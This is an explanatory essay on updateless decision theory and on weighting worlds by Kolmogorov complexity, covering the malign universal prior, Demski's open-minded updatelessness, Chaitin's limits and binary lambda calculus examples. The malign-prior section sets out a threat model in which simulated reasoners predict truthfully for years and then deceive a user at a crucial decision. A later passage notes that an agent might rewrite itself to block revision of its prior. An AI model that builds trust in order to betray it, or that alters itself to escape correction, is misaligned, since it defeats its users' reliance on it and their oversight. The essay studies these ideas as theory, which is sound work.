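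The simplest version is still the weighted sum in the formula for EU(f), with a utility of 1 for each program that outputs A and 0 for the rest. Slepnev also considers an agent that balances paperclips and staples by minimising |P(A) − P(B)|, where B is a string for a staple and P is the universal prior. That goal doesn't give each world a fixed utility, because another program that outputs A is good if there are too many staples elsewhere and bad if there are too many paperclips.

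A commenter objected that the physical state of a computer's memory looks nothing like the string it stores. Someone replied that a relatively short program could convert one into the other. A further comment disputed this and proposed testing it by running a computer built out of Game of Life cells for a while, then trying to extract the contents of its memory from the raw data. If finding and decoding A takes many bits, the agent's influence on A's total weight is tiny, but the agent would behave in much the same way because it can't affect the rest of the sum.

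Slepnev called the idea scary because well-meaning people might be tempted to use it with strings that describe happy human brains. He thought this could work and even be better than some other AI, but we would lose many human values.

### Reasoners inside simple worlds

If an agent inside one of the universal prior's programs can influence the prior, so can others inside those programs. Paul Christiano argued that this makes the prior "malign", and the page *Malign Prior Arguments* lists several posts on his argument. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* applies the argument to someone who uses the prior to predict observations before an important decision.

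1. Some short programs simulate universes in which intelligent beings evolve.
2. These beings discover that their physics is simple, and realise that some programs read outputs from places they can control.
3. They care about what happens in other universes, so they look for universes where people rely on the prior for important decisions.
4. They write out correct predictions of what those people observe, so that programs reading them keep their weight.
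5. When a crucial decision arrives, they write whatever will lead to the result they want.

The shortest program that predicts our observations might simulate another universe whose inhabitants do the predicting. A joke programming language illustrates why. Every letter must appear ten times in a row, except inside quotation marks, but one command runs quoted text as ordinary Python. For almost any task, the shortest program is therefore ordinary Python in quotation marks, which loses any safety features of the new language.

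The same post estimates that describing the Game of Life, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a rule for reading off an output might take about 16 bytes in total, with 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. Someone using the prior for an important decision would have at least a million bytes of observations. These figures are guesses, but the gap between them leaves a lot of room for complicated explanations of the data.

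The choice of machine also matters, because the beings can concentrate on universes whose inhabitants use a machine on which the beings' own physics is simple. If between one in a billion and one in a million universes are like this, ignoring the others gains the beings 20 to 30 bits. If only one decision in a thousand is important, ignoring the rest gains about ten more. One proposed defence is to make the machine depend on very precise historical data, so that outsiders can't easily work out which prior people will use.

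The beings could predict correctly for years and then fail once, when it matters, without violating Solomonoff induction's performance guarantees. Those guarantees limit the total error but not when it occurs. A predictor that gives the truth a probability of 1/1000 on one occasion adds only about 10 bits to its total loss, so a limit of 100 bits allows ten such failures.

Another objection is that a program that predicts well and then turns against its user must be longer than one that just predicts well. The reply is that the betrayal comes from the plans of beings that the program simulates rather than from extra code, so it adds no bits.

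A critic of Christiano's argument raised what seems a harder problem. The beings can't observe how the program that contains them produces its output. If it has 80 relevant instructions and each could do one of three things, there are 3^80 possibilities, and intelligence doesn't help the beings choose among them. Christiano answered that they can write on many possible channels at once, so they don't have to choose. Their writing only has to be easier to read than the alternative, such as a camera on Earth that nobody built with the program's output in mind. If a fraction 2^−600 of the ways to read an output from their universe pick up something they control, and only 2^−1000 pick up the camera, they have a large advantage. But the argument depends on these numbers, which he made up for illustration.

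Cole Wyeth used to reject the argument because he thought that if the prior gives serious weight to a simulation, so should we. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* explains that Solomonoff induction doesn't assume it is running on a computer inside the world. It therefore needs bits to specify that its data come from a sensor on a robot and not, for example, from the inside of a star. Adversaria, Wyeth's name for the simulating universe, would simulate only places with decision-makers, so the simulation hypothesis needs few extra bits for this information. However, Wyeth thinks that moments simple enough for Adversaria to single out must become rarer with time, and that each one that passes without interference is evidence against the hypothesis. He guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

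A UDT agent adds up weighted utility across worlds instead of trying to predict which world it is in. Suppose beings in another universe simulate the agent's program S with the same input X that it receives in ours, and reward it for some output. Their world program then depends on S, so the agent counts the utility there at that world's full weight. If their world is ten bits simpler than ours, it has 1,024 times the weight. The agent would then give up one unit of utility in our world for 1/500 of a unit in theirs, which counts as much as about two units in ours.

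In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one participant said he would refuse to do what such simulators want, because they simulate only people who would give in. That is a good policy against threats, and UDT can adopt it. But if the simulators offer a reward, the exchange is profitable by the agent's own weights. Another participant thought that any agent whose prior gives too much weight to slightly simpler universes could fall for such a scam. An agent that updates might learn something when the simulators failed to keep their promises, but a UDT agent keeps the weights it started with.

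### Open-minded updatelessness

Abram Demski thinks this is a general problem with committing to a prior. He imagines Omega coming back every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 a week. For UDT with equal weights, paying every week is no different in principle from paying once, so the agent pays forever. Demski expects many people to have doubts by the hundredth week, and still more if Omega uses a binary digit of π instead of a coin.

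Demski's other example is Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward any agent that updates in the ordinary way in all other worlds. Suppose Lizard World has about a millionth (2^−20) of the weight of Earth. Refusing to pay in one ordinary counterfactual mugging loses the agent $4,950 on average, so a UDT agent will refuse if the lizards offer more than about $5.2 billion for refusing, however sure it is of being on Earth. A broad prior such as Solomonoff's contains many strange worlds, and Demski concludes that an agent with such a prior will often act on imaginary incentives instead of what it has learned.

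A commenter suggested that for every world that rewards an action there may be another that punishes it. Demski granted that he had overstated the problem, but didn't expect everything to cancel. Another commenter asked how this differs from a Bayesian never eating apples because he thinks God will reward him after death. Demski replied that the ways an updating agent can deal with such beliefs don't help UDT with the lizards.

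Demski considers a condition he calls eventual learning. Let P_n be the original prior updated on the first n observations. At each time, the agent follows UDT with some P_n. The index n may lag well behind the agent's latest observation, but it must increase without limit. This agent can still pay in an ordinary counterfactual mugging, but if it is repeatedly asked to pay because of the same coin toss, it eventually stops. Demski uses the condition to show that UDT can fail to learn in ways that seem bad, but he doesn't insist on it as a rule of rationality.

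His own view is that we should be open-minded about which prior is correct. Suppose people have narrowed their own prior down to two candidates, and an AI could find out which one they would endorse. If acting on a compromise between the two would be catastrophic according to the better one, they would want the AI to update on its discovery, even if it stays updateless about coin tosses. An earlier version of the idea let an agent revise its prior when it became aware of new possibilities or reflected on how to choose priors.

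Slepnev asked why ordinary UDT couldn't handle this, since a policy can already specify what to do in each case. Demski answered with the example of an AI that doesn't know whether its makers value rainbows or puppies. It gives each possibility a weight of 0.5 and will find out which is true. Filling a universe with rainbows is worth 100 if the makers value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The value of each policy depends on whether each possible set of values applies only to the world where the makers hold it, or to both worlds.

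| Policy | Values apply to one world | Values apply to both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whichever the makers value | 95 | 95 |

In the first case, the best policy is to learn what the makers value and act on it. In the second, making rainbows in the puppy world also counts as a gain under the rainbow hypothesis, and the AI makes rainbows whatever it finds out. As in counterfactual mugging, a choice made in one world produces a gain in another, so the original weights still determine the decision.

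Under Demski's proposal, an agent that will later revise its prior gives up some deals that looked good under the original one, so it has a reason to rewrite itself to prevent the revision. One critic argued that for any single decision, the agent has to choose between the benefits of learning and those of commitment. Demski thinks it can have some of each over a series of decisions. He imagines two versions of the agent, one for each result of the coin toss, bargaining over how often to pay. Both start with $500, and Omega makes its offer five times. If the agent pays k times, the version that Omega asks for money ends up with 500 − 100k dollars and the other with 500 + 10,000k. UDT with equal weights would pay all five times, leaving the version that pays with nothing. Maximising the product of the two amounts, a standard solution to bargaining problems, means paying only twice, which leaves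 them with $300 and $20,500. Demski admits that the version that pays gets nothing in return and has no reason to bargain, unless this is part of some larger agreement.

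## Why the comparisons are hard to calculate

In counterfactual mugging, the agent's choice changes once the tails world's description is more than 6.64 bits longer than the heads world's. The examples so far have assumed description lengths of 300 bits for S and 1,000 bits for a template. Comparing two actual worlds would require finding the lengths of their descriptions, which no general method can do.

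### Bounds that only come down

K isn't computable, but a computer can approximate it from above. The lecture slides *Universal Learning* give a procedure. Let q be the text of a world program.

1. Begin with a crude upper bound, the length of q plus a constant, which is enough for a program that just prints q.
2. Start every program shorter than the bound and run them all in parallel, one step at a time.
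3. If a program halts and has printed q, take its length as the new bound, and stop all programs of that length or longer.
4. Carry on with the rest.

The bound never rises, and it reaches K(q) after a finite time, because the shortest program for q eventually halts. But an observer can't tell when the bound has reached K(q), because some shorter programs will still be running and one of them might still print q.

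If we knew the longest time that a halting program of a given length can run, we could run every program of that length for that long and discard any still running. No algorithm can calculate this limit for every length. BusyBeaverWiki's *Lambda Calculus* describes a related function, BBλ(n), for binary lambda calculus, a language whose programs are strings of bits. BBλ(n) is the size of the largest finished result that any n-bit program produces, and it grows faster than every computable function.

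A computer can approximate each weight 2^−K from below, because the estimated weight rises whenever the bound on the length falls. But the estimated ratio of two weights can move in either direction. Suppose the best programs found so far take 1,200 bits for world A and 1,210 for world B, which makes A about a thousand times heavier. If the search then finds a program of 1,195 bits for B, B becomes 32 times heavier than A. Whether an agent pays Omega might therefore depend on whether it stops searching before or after it finds the shorter program.

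The calculation is harder still if a law's weight is the combined weight of all the programs that specify it. As Lang explains in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, a computer probably can't approximate that weight even from below, because there seems to be no general way to recognise which programs specify the law.

### What a formal theory can prove

Proving that A is more complex than B could provide the certainty that the search can't, but it requires a lower bound on K(A) as well as a short program for B. Gregory Chaitin showed that a consistent formal system can prove such bounds only up to some fixed limit.

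Suppose a theory F proves only true statements, and a program that lists its proofs takes 5,000 bits. With another 500 bits of instructions, the program can search those proofs for one showing that some string w has complexity K(w) > 10,000, and then print w. Writing the number 10,000 takes about 14 more bits, for a total of about 5,514. If this program ever printed a string, that string's complexity would be at most about 5,514, so F would have proved something false. F therefore can't prove that any particular string has complexity above 10,000, although all but finitely many strings do.

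Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, concluded that it takes about n bits of axioms to prove that a particular n-bit string is random, meaning that it has no description much shorter than itself. He compared the complexity of a theory's axioms to how much information they can yield.

Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin’s Incompleteness Theorem*, argues that people have read too much into this. The complexity of a theory puts a ceiling on the lower bounds it can prove, but the actual limit may be far below the ceiling, and it doesn't measure the theory's strength. An earlier critic, Michiel van Lambalgen, had pointed to infinitely many theories of increasing strength that all have the same limit. Raatikainen goes further and shows that for any theory F one can number the programs so that the limit is zero. (He measures complexity by a program's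 number in a list, not by its length in bits.)

Raatikainen finds a program that searches F's proofs for a statement that some number has a complexity above zero, prints that number, and is itself program 0 in the new list. If the search succeeded, the printed number would have complexity zero and F would have proved a falsehood, so the search never succeeds. Even if F is the standard axioms of set theory, it can't prove that anything has a complexity above zero. A commenter on LessWrong hoped that Chaitin's limit might be high enough for every hypothesis people care about, but Raatikainen's result means that the strength of our mathematics can't guarantee this.

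A theory that can't prove lower bounds on K above its limit also can't prove that K(A) exceeds K(B) by more than that limit. Since K(B) can't be negative, such a proof would show that K(A) is above the limit. Smaller differences might be provable in some cases, but a proof that K(A) > 1,195 must rule out every program of up to 1,195 bits, including all those that run forever without printing A.

Extra axioms would help if we had the right ones. Chaitin proves that about n bits of axioms are enough to determine every string of complexity up to n. One suitable axiom states how many programs of up to n bits halt. We could run all of these programs until that many had halted, and we would know that the rest never will. For worlds of about 1,200 bits, the missing information is a single number of about 1,200 bits, which no algorithm can find in general.

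We could also get axioms by tossing coins. Fewer than 2^990 strings have a complexity below 990, so if we toss a coin 1,000 times, the chance that the result has a complexity of at least 990 is over 99.9%. We could then add an axiom saying that the result is at least that complex, with little risk of being wrong. *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (2013) finds that this method doesn't help to prove interesting new theorems. It also works only for strings that come from the coin, whereas the texts of worlds A and B are given in advance.

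### A Newcomb world in code

The lengths of actual texts are easy to count, and small programs show how useful such counts can be. In *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, Tromp (2006) turned the lambda calculus, a notation in which everything is a function, into a language of bits. The language has three constructions and very short interpreters.

| Construction | Code |
|---|---|
| λM, a function with body M | 00, then the code of M |
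| M N, the function M applied to N | 01, then the codes of M and N |
| the i-th argument, counting outwards from the nearest λ | i ones, then a zero |

Programs without free variables are self-delimiting in this code. True is the function that takes two arguments and returns the first, written λλ2 and encoded as 0000110. False returns the second, and is written λλ1 and encoded as 000010.

A toy agent S receives True if the predictor is unreliable and False if it is reliable, and outputs True to take only the closed box. S outputs the opposite of its input, so it takes only the closed box when the predictor is reliable. Here are two ways to write this function.

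- S is λλλ 3 1 2, which takes 19 bits. It gives the truth value two further arguments in reverse order.
- S′ is λ 1 False True, which takes 21 bits. It uses the truth value to choose between False and True.

The world program should output the prediction and the choice as a pair. The utility function can convert the pair into dollars, so the program doesn't need to mention money. In one version, the predictor and the player both call S on the input False:

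(λλ 1 (2 False) (2 False)) S

In another, the predictor runs S′ and the player runs S:

λ 1 (S′ False) (S False)

In bits, with spaces added for legibility, they look like this.

```
S called twice, 53 bits
01 00 00 01 01 10  01 110 000010  01 110 000010  0000000101111010110

S′ predicts and S plays, 64 bits
00 01 01 10  01 000101100000100000110 000010  01 0000000101111010110 000010
```

By text length, the world with two calls to S has 2^11 = 2,048 times the weight of the other, because its program is 11 bits shorter. The other program needs 21 bits to write out S′, while the program with two calls needs 10 extra bits to call S by name. The length of S doesn't affect the difference, because each program contains S once. If the other program instead contained a separately written predictor of 300 bits, the difference would be 290 bits.

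In a second language, every program begins with an extra bit. If the bit is 0, the machine runs the rest as ordinary binary lambda calculus. If it is 1, the machine treats the rest as a player and runs a built-in Newcomb game with S′ as the predictor. Milovanov's universal machine allows the same choice, because its designer can decide what programs that begin with a 1 mean.

| World program | Binary lambda calculus | Second language |
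|---|---|---|
| Both answers stored as True, with no S | 22 bits | 23 bits |
| One run of S supplies both answers | 45 bits | 46 bits |
| S called twice | 53 bits | 54 bits |
| S′ predicts and S plays | 64 bits | 20 bits |

The program with S′ goes from last place to first. It now has 2^34 (about 17 billion) times the weight of the program with two calls to S. A less blatant change would also reverse the order of these two programs. If a leading 1 only made S′ available as a library routine, the program with S′ would take 49 bits, 5 fewer than the one with two calls.

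The invariance theorem holds for this pair of languages. Switching from the first language to the second adds at most 1 bit, and switching back adds at most 44. But any ranking based on a difference of only 11 bits could still change without violating the theorem.

The weights do not affect the decision in this example. Both worlds that depend on S reward taking only the closed box, so that output is best with any positive weights. But suppose the utility function assigned one unit of value to taking only the closed box in the world with two calls, and one unit to taking both boxes in the world with S′. Then the agent would take only the closed box under the first language and both boxes under the second.

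The exercise gives the exact lengths of particular texts in particular languages, and shows that sharing code can save more bits than the naming adds. It doesn't give the value of K for any of those texts. Even the table contains a shorter way to write the same game, which saves 8 bits by using one run of S for both answers. If the weights are 2^−K(P_i), we need the shortest description of each text, which might generate the text indirectly.

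General results about K come with constants that would be far larger than these differences. *Binary Lambda Calculus*, a web page on Tromp's language, gives some of them. By the easy half of the chain rule, describing a pair takes at most 657 bits more than describing its first member and then the second given the first. An interpreter for Brainfuck, a language with eight instructions, takes 829 bits in Tromp's language, and the page leaves writing an interpreter for Tromp's language in Brainfuck as an exercise. Tromp designed his language to keep such constants small. The constants come from specific programs, so they are upper bounds. The best possible constants may be lower, but nobody can calculate them in general.

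### Bounds between related programs

Two complexities can sometimes be compared even when neither is known. If a computable procedure always turns one text into another, the second text's complexity can exceed the first's by at most a constant, roughly the length of the procedure.

The instruction "replace the predictor with the player's algorithm" turns the program with S′ into the program with two calls to S. Suppose this instruction takes 40 bits, including overheads. The reverse edit has to supply S′, so it might take 340 bits if S′ is a separately written algorithm of 300 bits. The program with two calls to S therefore has at least 2^−40 and at most 2^340 times the weight of the program with S′. If S′ is just S with the variables renamed, and the renaming also takes 40 bits, the two weights are within a factor of 2^40 of each other.

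Such bounds are too loose to settle counterfactual mugging. Dai's program for it takes the result of the coin toss as an argument. If we write the program in binary lambda calculus and let True stand for heads, the text for heads is one bit longer, because True takes 7 bits and False takes 6. By text length, the heads world then has half the weight of the tails world, and the agent should pay. With weights of 2^−K, however, we would have to bound the difference in complexity using an edit that swaps the argument. Just reversing a truth value takes 19 bits with S, and the edit also has to find the right place in the text. A bound of, say, 60 bits doesn't show that the complexities differ by less than 6.64 bits.

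The bounds become more useful as the number of copies grows. The same web page gives a 66-bit program that joins two copies of its input, so a string written twice has a plain complexity of at most the string's length plus 66 bits. For a 300-bit algorithm, the bound is 366 bits, compared with 600 bits for writing it out twice. Specifying a million copies takes few more bits than specifying one, since the number 1,000,000 takes only 31 bits in the earlier self-delimiting code.

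The description of a world where n players all run S grows roughly as the logarithm of n. If the players instead run unrelated, incompressible algorithms of 300 bits each, the description grows by 300 bits per player. If translating between two universal machines adds at most 829 bits in either direction, changing machines can alter the difference between the two descriptions by at most 1,658 bits. With seven players the difference is about 1,800 bits, so the world where everyone runs S gets more weight on both machines. For any pair of machines, the same world gets more weight on both once there are enough players. The same reasoning applies to long lists of random choices. But it assumes that the algorithms are incompressible, which is true of most strings but, by Chaitin's theorem, can be proved for at most finitely many particular ones.

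### Which worlds depend on the agent

Even with a correct table of weights, the agent would still have to find out which worlds its choice affects. For example, a world program could search for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and call S to play Newcomb's problem if it finds one. The program would be quite short, since generating all the primes takes at most 167 bits in binary lambda calculus. But if Goldbach's conjecture is true, no such number exists and the program never calls S.

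We can replace the search with any other program and have the world call S only if that program halts. An algorithm that could always tell whether a world depends on S would therefore solve the halting problem. No such algorithm exists, so the agent has to rely on its mathematical intuition.

Errors in the intuition can matter as much as errors in the weights, because the comparison multiplies the intuition's probabilities by the weights. If the agent gives a probability of 1/1,000 to a dependence that is certain, it undervalues the world about as much as if it had overestimated the description length by ten bits.

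### Weights that a computer can calculate

One way out is to replace K with something computable. Levin's Kt adds a charge for running time:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \left(|p| + \log_2 t_p\right)$$

where p runs over the programs that output x, and t_p is the number of steps p takes. Doubling the time costs as much as adding a bit, so a program's weight is 2^−|p| divided by its running time. Once we have found a program with a total of 40, a better program of 30 bits would have to finish in fewer than 2^10 steps. This gives every rival a deadline, and the search can end with a certain answer. In practice, the search is hopeless for large worlds, because confirming a total of 1,300 could take more than 2^1300 steps.

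For the toy programs, the penalty for running time hardly matters. If each substitution of an argument into a function counts as one step, the program with two calls to S takes 7 steps and the one with S′ takes 6. The ratio of their weights therefore falls from 2,048 to 2,048 × 6/7, or about 1,755.

Counting running time matters far more when physics has to produce the agent. In an earlier example, a world with S written out took 1,300 bits to describe and a world whose physics produces S took 1,200, so the physical world was 2^100 times heavier. If the first runs for 2^40 steps and the second for 2^400, adding the base-2 logarithm of each running time gives totals of 1,340 and 1,600 bits, and the physical world becomes 2^260 times lighter.

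Penalizing running time also lowers the weight of programs that simulate many copies of the agent. If the simulations take up most of the running time, a program that simulates a million copies one after another takes about a million times as long as a program that simulates one, so its weight is about a million times smaller. An agent that values every copy equally would then gain nothing from the extra copies, because the lower weight cancels out their number.

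Schmidhuber bases his speed prior on a procedure that runs all programs together and computes each universe as quickly as its fastest program, up to a constant factor. He gives each universe a prior probability inversely proportional to the time and space this procedure needs to compute it. He proves that the best way to predict a future y from a past x is to minimise the Levin complexity (Kt) of the pair, so the speed prior and Kt favour similar worlds.

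Both measures replace one kind of dependence on the machine with another. If one machine takes t² steps to do what another does in t, the penalty for time doubles. A world that takes 2^400 steps on the faster machine gets 400 extra bits on the slower one. This difference grows for worlds that take longer, whereas the constant for K stays the same for every world. Anyone using these weights also has to explain why a world should matter less because it is slow to compute. Schmidhuber's justification is that whoever computed our universe would have had limited resources, but that gives no reason to someone who doesn't think anyone computed it.

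File compressors are much faster, but they find only certain kinds of pattern. *Binary Lambda Calculus* gives a 55-bit program that outputs 65,536 ones. gzip compresses the same output to 344 bits, and bzip2 compresses it to 352. Weights based on gzip would therefore be too small by a factor of at least 2^289, or about 10^87. The two compressors' results also differ by 8 bits, which is more than the threshold in counterfactual mugging.

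A compressor of this kind saves space when the same sequence appears twice, so it shortens a world's text that contains two identical copies of S. It would lose most of that saving if the second copy had different variable names. It would also barely shorten the output of a short program that generates random-looking digits. Weighting worlds by compressed length would thus favour worlds with visible repetition over worlds with simple but hidden rules.

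### Kolmogorov complexity in arguments about physics

Difficulties like these led some LessWrong participants to argue that Kolmogorov complexity does not belong in discussions of physical theories. One proposed the rule that mentioning it there always indicates confusion. Another wanted to extend the rule to every subject except algorithmic information theory and recommended plain Bayesian reasoning instead. When someone pointed out that Bayesian reasoning needs a prior, a further reply was that people should discuss only the likelihood ratio, the factor by which evidence favours one hypothesis over another.

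The dispute began with cousin_it's claim that theories with the same testable predictions count as one hypothesis. A commenter objected that "God made the world look exactly as if evolution had occurred" makes the same predictions as evolution but is a worse theory because it adds an entity. He preferred the simpler theory because it is easier to think with, not because it is more likely to be true. The reply was that, for that purpose, he should rank theories by running time rather than length, since the shortest program is often slow. For example, the fastest known methods for multiplying large matrices are much more complicated than the obvious one.

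cousin_it, who had by then apologised for the original post, thought that ranking equivalent theories by truth led to absurdities. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics are two formulations of the same physics, and on his opponents' view at most one could be true. Which one it was would depend on the programming language. The same would go for two copies of a theory that differ only in how they define the real numbers.

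Another participant tried to distinguish two cases. If two theories are mathematically equivalent, they are the same theory. If they share the part that makes the predictions but one adds a further claim, the addition makes that theory less probable. He put evolution with a deceptive creator and quantum mechanics with collapse in the second category.

Commenters also disagreed about what to hold fixed. One said that we should always compare theories in the same language and leave out the length of the language's own description. Someone replied that a language with a single instruction for printing the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would then be as good as any other, and that counting the length of the language's description prevents this kind of cheating.

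A UDT agent can't follow the advice to discuss only likelihood ratios, because if two worlds always give it the same inputs, the likelihood ratio is 1 and only the prior weights can favor one over the other. Distinguishing equivalent theories from theories with something added does help, because it matches the kind of comparison we can prove. If a short instruction removes the collapse rule from a program for quantum mechanics, the program without the rule is at most slightly more complex than the program with it. Proving that adding the rule increases complexity by at least r bits requires a lower bound, which the edit doesn't provide. In the example of the quantum coin toss, the agent's choice depended on whether r was above 0.585, and an edit that takes a few dozen bits to describe doesn't settle that.
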